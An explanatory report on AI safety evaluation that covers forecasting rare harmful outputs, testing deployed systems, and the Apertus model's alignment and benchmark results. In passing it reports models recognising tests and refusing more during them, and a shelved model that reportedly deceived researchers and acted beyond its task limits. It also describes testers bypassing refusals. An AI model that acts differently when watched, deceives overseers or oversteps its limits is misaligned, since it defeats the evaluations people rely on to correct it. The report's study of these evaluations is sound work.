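A small test can provide some information about harm that it is too small to observe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a given harmful output, even if the output never appears. Most prompts have a tiny probability, and the few highest ones account for much of the risk. As the number of prompts grows, the highest probability among them also tends to grow, and often in a regular way. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

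$$-\log Q(n) \approx a\, n^{-k}$$

where $a$ and $k$ are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least $10^{-6}$ of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least $10^{-4}$. Moving from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies the exponent by two thirds. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will reach about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will reach about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have found no harmful answers.

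Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low, and so understated the risk, 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests instead of only the most dangerous ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

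The main experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without generating text. A model can express the same information in many other ways, so these probabilities understate the risk. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key terms. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any request would produce useful instructions more than half the time.

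The method could help a developer judge whether, despite a clean test result, the highest probabilities are rising fast enough to cause trouble after release. It assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, and Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when users send other kinds. None of their forecasts reached beyond 500,000 prompts, and a popular chatbot receives far more than that every day.

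### Is the released system the one tested?

A chatbot combines a model with a system prompt, sampling settings and often filters that block some requests or answers, and each of these affects the harm rate. In MLCommons' results, Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B were both graded Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their outputs. A company that installs either model without the filter therefore can't rely on the Good grade. The system prompt can affect the harm rate just as much, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

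MLCommons requires systems that advertise an AILuminate grade to use the same weights, system prompt and safety features as in the test. A company that adds a new system prompt must present the resulting system as untested. This rule is sensible but hard to follow when thousands of businesses adapt a model, because the original developer can't test every version in advance. The developer can test a varied sample of system prompts and tools, report the worst results along with the average, and tell customers which changes call for a new test. Monitoring after release can catch some of what the tests missed.

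Even an unchanged system may behave differently in a test than it does with users. Intelligibberish's *Why AI Safety Testing Can't Be Trusted* (2026) quotes a warning from the 2026 International AI Safety Report that models are increasingly able to tell tests from real use. A model that recognizes a test could refuse more often during it. Prompts from real conversations make recognition less likely because they look like ordinary use.

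### What the developer does with the result

A safety evaluation lowers risk only if the developer responds to a bad result, for example by collecting more data, retraining the model, adding a filter or cancelling the release.

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the limits of its tasks, according to press reports summarized by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The case illustrates how test results can affect a release, but it isn't evidence about offline alignment.

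More commonly, the developer turns the prompts that drew harmful answers into new preference pairs, as in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, and aligns the model again. Because the model has now been trained on those prompts, the next evaluation needs new ones to test how it handles unfamiliar requests.

Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. A model with a true harm rate of 0.5% has an 8% chance of giving no harmful answers to 500 prompts. If a developer trains ten such models and tests each on a fresh sample of 500, the chance that at least one passes and can be released is 57%. This is a realistic concern because developers often train many versions with different settings. The remedy is to choose the best version with one set of prompts and then test only that version on another set, with the passing score fixed in advance.

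Adding a filter is faster than retraining. A filter that blocks 90% of harmful answers would reduce a harm rate of 1% to 0.1%. If it also blocked 3% of harmless answers, it would withhold 30,000 of every million harmless answers, so the developer has to measure over-refusal again with the filter in place. The filter and the judge should also be different models. If the same model does both jobs, it blocks every answer it would flag as the judge, and the reported harm rate falls to zero while the harmful answers it misses still reach users. MLCommons keeps the details of AILuminate's judges secret partly to prevent developers from using them as filters.

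## Apertus: a released model aligned offline with reward scores

Apertus is a Swiss language model that EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The developers published the weights, training data and code, so outsiders can follow its alignment from prompts to safety tests. They aligned it offline, using QRPO on answers that other models and the reference model had generated in advance. The appendices of the paper *Apertus*, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, describe each step.

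### Prompts and answers

Long before alignment, the developers filtered web documents in nine languages, dropping the 5% that a classifier rated most toxic. They then used about 4.2 million examples in 149 languages for supervised fine-tuning, few of which dealt with safety. One set of 46,808 examples combined safety with ordinary chat, and 226 examples explained the project's charter. Another 10,793 came from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply fulfill.

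For alignment, the developers took prompts from the preference data of OLMo 2, another fully open model, and removed those with restrictive licenses. The language model Qwen3-32B then rated how much the answer to each prompt would depend on a person's ideology, from 0 for a multiplication problem to 3 for a question about parents' right to withdraw children from lessons. Its labels agreed with those of human volunteers 73% of the time, while any two volunteers agreed with each other 66% of the time. After adding two sets of prompts on toxic and contested subjects, the developers had 380,537 standard prompts and 72,698 controversial ones.

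This split determined how each answer was rewarded, but it sorted prompts by ideology rather than danger. A request to flood online forums with misleading claims about vaccines counted as controversial. A question about making a poison could easily have been classed as standard, because it has a factual answer.

Five Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 72 billion parameters wrote answers to every prompt. For a standard prompt, each model wrote one answer under its default instructions and one under instructions to be truthful, helpful or honest, and one model also wrote an answer based on the charter. The reference model, Apertus after supervised fine-tuning, wrote ten more. The developers scored all 21 answers and kept two for training. They chose one from the answers that scored higher than all ten of the reference model's, and the other from the answers that scored below the 20th percentile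 of those ten. Early experiments had shown a slight advantage for such extremes.

The developers set beta at 5 and divided it by the answer's length in tokens, which gave an average of about 0.03. At that value, QRPO makes an answer more likely only if the answer scores higher than about 89% of the reference model's answers. In their comparisons, QRPO and DPO did about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter model, and QRPO did better on the larger one.

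### A reward model and a charter

A public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored the answers to standard prompts. It has a high safety score on RewardBench 2 but is sensitive to translation, which is a weakness here because the project covers so many languages.

For controversial prompts, the reward came from the Swiss AI Charter, a set of 11 articles that the developers based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus. One article covers preventing harm, including by refusing harmful requests. Others cover accuracy, courtesy, privacy, professional advice and human control. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, read the whole charter, a prompt and an answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9 without explanation. The developers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. For example, if the judge put 60% on 7, 30% on 6 and 10%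 on 2, the score was 6.2. The judge then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs. Their order matters most because training makes only answers near the top more likely.

The developers surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter. Excluding neutral replies, an average of 97% agreed that chatbots should follow each article, and 91% of all replies on preventing harm were "always" or "definitely". But general principles are easy to agree with, and the survey did not ask people to rate particular answers. They might disagree more about those, since one person can find a warning responsible that another finds preachy.

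It is also uncertain how well the judge recognized harm. To test the judge, the developers had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse step by step and checked whether the scores fell. The faults Qwen3-32B could add included false facts, bad logic, typing errors and missing parts, but not dangerous content. Because the judge gave a single score for all 11 articles, one quality could make up for another, and a clear, well-organized harmful answer could outscore a clumsy refusal.

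In the talk *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders, describes the judges as a diverse group of strong open-weight models. The Apertus paper names only one judge, Qwen3-32B, which had also sorted the prompts and written some of the answers. Any blind spot in that model could therefore affect all three steps.

### When all ten reference answers are harmful

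QRPO's reward depends on whether an answer beats the reference model's ten attempts, not on whether it is acceptable. Suppose the reference model answers a dangerous request harmfully all ten times, with scores from −9.0 for complete instructions to −3.2 for a vague outline. With beta at 0.03, four possible training answers would have these targets:

| Training answer | Score | Rank | Target probability, relative to the reference model |
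|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | +6.0 | 1.0 | 33 times |
| Another model's harmful answer, slightly vaguer than the outline | −3.0 | 1.0 | 33 times |
| The reference model's vague outline | −3.2 | 1.0 | 33 times |
| The reference model's second-worst answer | −8.4 | 0.2 | one 11-billionth |

The least harmful answer gets the same top rank as the refusal, and training makes both more likely. This follows from the formula. The developers do not report it as a failure of Apertus.

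The selection rule reduces the problem but does not remove it. The better training answer must outscore all ten reference answers, so it has to come from another model, which may well have refused. But if other models give three refusals and two slightly vaguer instructions, all five answers qualify, and the rule can pick any of them.

Even when the refusal is chosen, the trained model may still rarely refuse. If the reference model refuses this request once in 1,000 attempts, a target of 33 times that probability is still only 3.3%. The limit is lower for short refusals because beta depends on length, and a 25-token refusal has a target of only 5 times its old probability. The refusal's nine-point lead over the outline would have made an enormous difference with raw scores at the same beta, but it is lost when scores are converted to ranks. The methods Matrenok and colleagues describe for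 reshaping ranks before training could raise the target for the top rank, but they could not separate two answers that share it.

This problem is largely confined to prompts that the model nearly always answers harmfully, such as requests in a language its safety training didn't cover. If a model answers a prompt harmfully 95% of the time, there is a 60% chance that all ten reference answers will be harmful, compared with about 1 in 1,000 if it does so half the time. A developer could find many of these prompts before training by checking the raw score of the best reference answer, and could then use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to refuse them.

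Training can also make the opposite error and penalize a good refusal. If all ten reference answers are good refusals, the second-worst has a rank of 0.2, and training pushes it down as hard as it pushes down the instructions in the last row of the table.

### Safety scores beside those of other models

The table compares both Apertus models with some of the 18 others the developers tested. The HarmBench columns give harm rates for direct requests and for adversarial prompts written by people. The next column gives the share of continuations of English text openings that Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe. ToxiGen tests whether a model recognizes subtly toxic statements, and guessing would score about 50%. BBQ tests whether a model answers questions without relying on stereotypes.

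| Model | HarmBench, direct | HarmBench, adversarial | Unsafe continuations | ToxiGen accuracy | BBQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 10.3% | 36.2% | 0.2% | 70.3% | 67.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 16.2% | 39.0% | 0.2% | 80.2% | 63.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 9.7% | 25.1% | 0.4% | 78.0% | 76.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.1% | 12.0% | 0.4% | 85.1% | 63.8% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
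| SmolLM3 3B | 50.6% | 51.2% | 1.7% | 56.7% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.7% | 41.6% | 0.5% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 42.0% | 0.4% | 84.7% | 73.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.1% | 53.5% | 0.1% | 86.3% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.1% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 86.2% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.3% | 17.4% | 0.2% | 84.0% | 72.9% |

The larger Apertus model does well on direct requests. None of the seven open-weight models in the comparison, whose makers release the weights but not the full training data, had a lower harm rate, and its rate is close to the middle of the other fully open models. On adversarial prompts, both Apertus models did worse than nine of the 11 other fully open models, though better than Llama and Gemma. The paper reports a combined HarmBench rate of 31.9% for the larger model. That figure fits a mixture of five adversarial prompts to every direct one, so it mostly measures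 adversarial robustness.

Apertus rarely continued ordinary text in a toxic way, but both models were worse than every open-weight model at recognizing subtle toxicity, and the larger was worse than the smaller. The project's strict data rules may explain a little of this weakness. In a separate experiment with a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model, removing fine-tuning data without permissive licenses lowered ToxiGen accuracy from 64% to 60%.

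The scores do not isolate QRPO's contribution, because the comparison includes the finished Apertus models but not the reference model. The developers also did not include a test of over-refusal, so it is unclear whether EuroLLM 9B is safer than Apertus or simply declines more requests of every kind.

### Twelve languages out of 149

LinguaSafe, the developers' main multilingual safety test, covers five kinds of harm in 12 languages and weights errors by severity. Lower scores are better. The table shows the unweighted average of the five category scores reported in *Apertus*.

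| Language | Apertus 70B | Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 46.6 | 51.7 |
| Serbian | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Arabic | 47.2 | 49.5 |
| Korean | 47.4 | 51.0 |
| Vietnamese | 47.6 | 51.4 |
| Russian | 47.6 | 49.7 |
| Chinese | 47.7 | 49.4 |
| Czech | 47.8 | 52.5 |
| Malay | 48.2 | 52.6 |
| Hungarian | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| English | 48.8 | 51.0 |
| Thai | 48.9 | 51.1 |

Scores differ surprisingly little between languages, and English is among the larger model's worst languages. They differ more between kinds of harm, with the larger model averaging 40 on crime and 55 on fairness and justice.

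These figures are not harm rates, because the test includes multiple-choice questions in which the model has to pick out the unsafe prompts, and a model can recognize a dangerous request and still fulfill it. The figures are also hard to compare with other models' results. LinguaSafe reports averages of 21 to 45 for open-weight models but calculates them differently.

The remaining 137 languages in the post-training data, including Switzerland's four official languages (German, French, Italian and Romansh), have no LinguaSafe score. The other safety benchmarks are in English. Romansh is probably the weakest case. Its roughly 46,000 fine-tuning examples teach the model to translate and to tell the regional varieties apart, so refusals in Romansh have to carry over from other languages. The experiments with Swahili showed that such transfer can fail badly. The developers acknowledge that their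 safety tests cover fewer languages than they trained on.

### Tests by hand

The developers also tested both models by hand for dangers that benchmarks tend to miss. Their tests covered weapons of mass destruction, military uses, medical misinformation, claims about private individuals, and disinformation in languages with little training text.

For weapons, testers first bypassed the model's refusals, since anyone with the weights can remove them. The model then gave fragments that a layperson might believe, but nothing complete and specific enough to be more useful than easily available sources. It consistently declined to give information about private individuals, but did less well when their names resembled those of public figures. It also resisted confirming false medical claims, but less reliably in languages with less training text. The developers considered this acceptable for release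 because other open-weight models did much worse, and said the risk needed more systematic testing.

They concluded that there was room for improvement but that nothing they found would have justified a delay. This is useful evidence about severe harms, which a benchmark of a few hundred prompts can easily miss. However, they do not report how many prompts they tried or how many answers failed, so their conclusion is weak evidence about how often harm occurs, and we cannot calculate an upper bound like the one for a fixed test with no failures.

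### Leaving adversarial prompts to filters

The developers chose not to pursue resistance to adversarial prompts and left that to filters in the finished product. Their main reason is that the weights are public, so anyone can train the model further and undo its refusals. Alignment therefore can't keep dangerous knowledge from a determined user. Cleaning the pretraining data is a better defense, because a model can't easily reveal what it never learned. They also argue that too much emphasis on safety makes a model less useful. A company that builds a product knows its users and can set a strict filter for a homework tutor and a looser one for a security research tool.

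The argument about public weights is convincing for skilled attackers but much less so for everyone else. Retraining a model takes some knowledge and computing power, which typing an adversarial prompt into a chatbot does not. Most people use whatever model the chatbot's operator has installed, so its default behavior matters for them. Open models can also resist adversarial prompts better than Apertus does. Qwen2.5 72B, whose weights are also public, answered 10.1% of the adversarial prompts harmfully and beat the larger Apertus on six of the paper's seven groups of capability benchmarks.

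Filters also help only if somebody installs them. According to its model card, *Apertus* has no output filter available, and the promised one is meant to remove personal data, not harmful answers. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derivative versions. Each operator would have to choose, test and maintain a filter, and a small newsroom or school may have nobody to do it. A reasonable compromise would have been to publish a recommended filter with the model, along with harm rates measured with and without it.

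### What changed in Apertus 1.5

The developers released Apertus 1.5 on July 24, 2026, after training both models on trillions of additional tokens. For alignment, they replaced QRPO with DPO, which they ran entirely online for the smaller model and offline, then online, for the larger one. Problems can still arise when all the answers to a prompt are harmful, because preference pairs also only rank answers against each other. This is less likely to arise in the larger model's offline stage, because the answers came from a pool of 24 models, at least one of which probably refused.

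The charter is now called the Apertus Charter. Public AI, which hosts the model internationally, says in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that version 1.5 follows the charter more closely, but gives no measurements. Users must now accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the weights, but there is still no output filter.

Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model card for the smaller version, lists the safety benchmarks without scores. HarmBench and LinguaSafe are no longer on the list, which now includes MultiJail and WMDP. Both address weaknesses in the first evaluation. MultiJail tests answers to harmful requests in languages other than English, and WMDP measures knowledge useful for building weapons and carrying out cyberattacks, regardless of whether the model refuses harmful requests.

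Apertus 1.5 also accepts images and audio, so a harmful request can now be made through a photograph or a recording. The card lists 33 image benchmarks, on subjects from reading charts to medical scans, and none tests whether the model refuses harmful requests.
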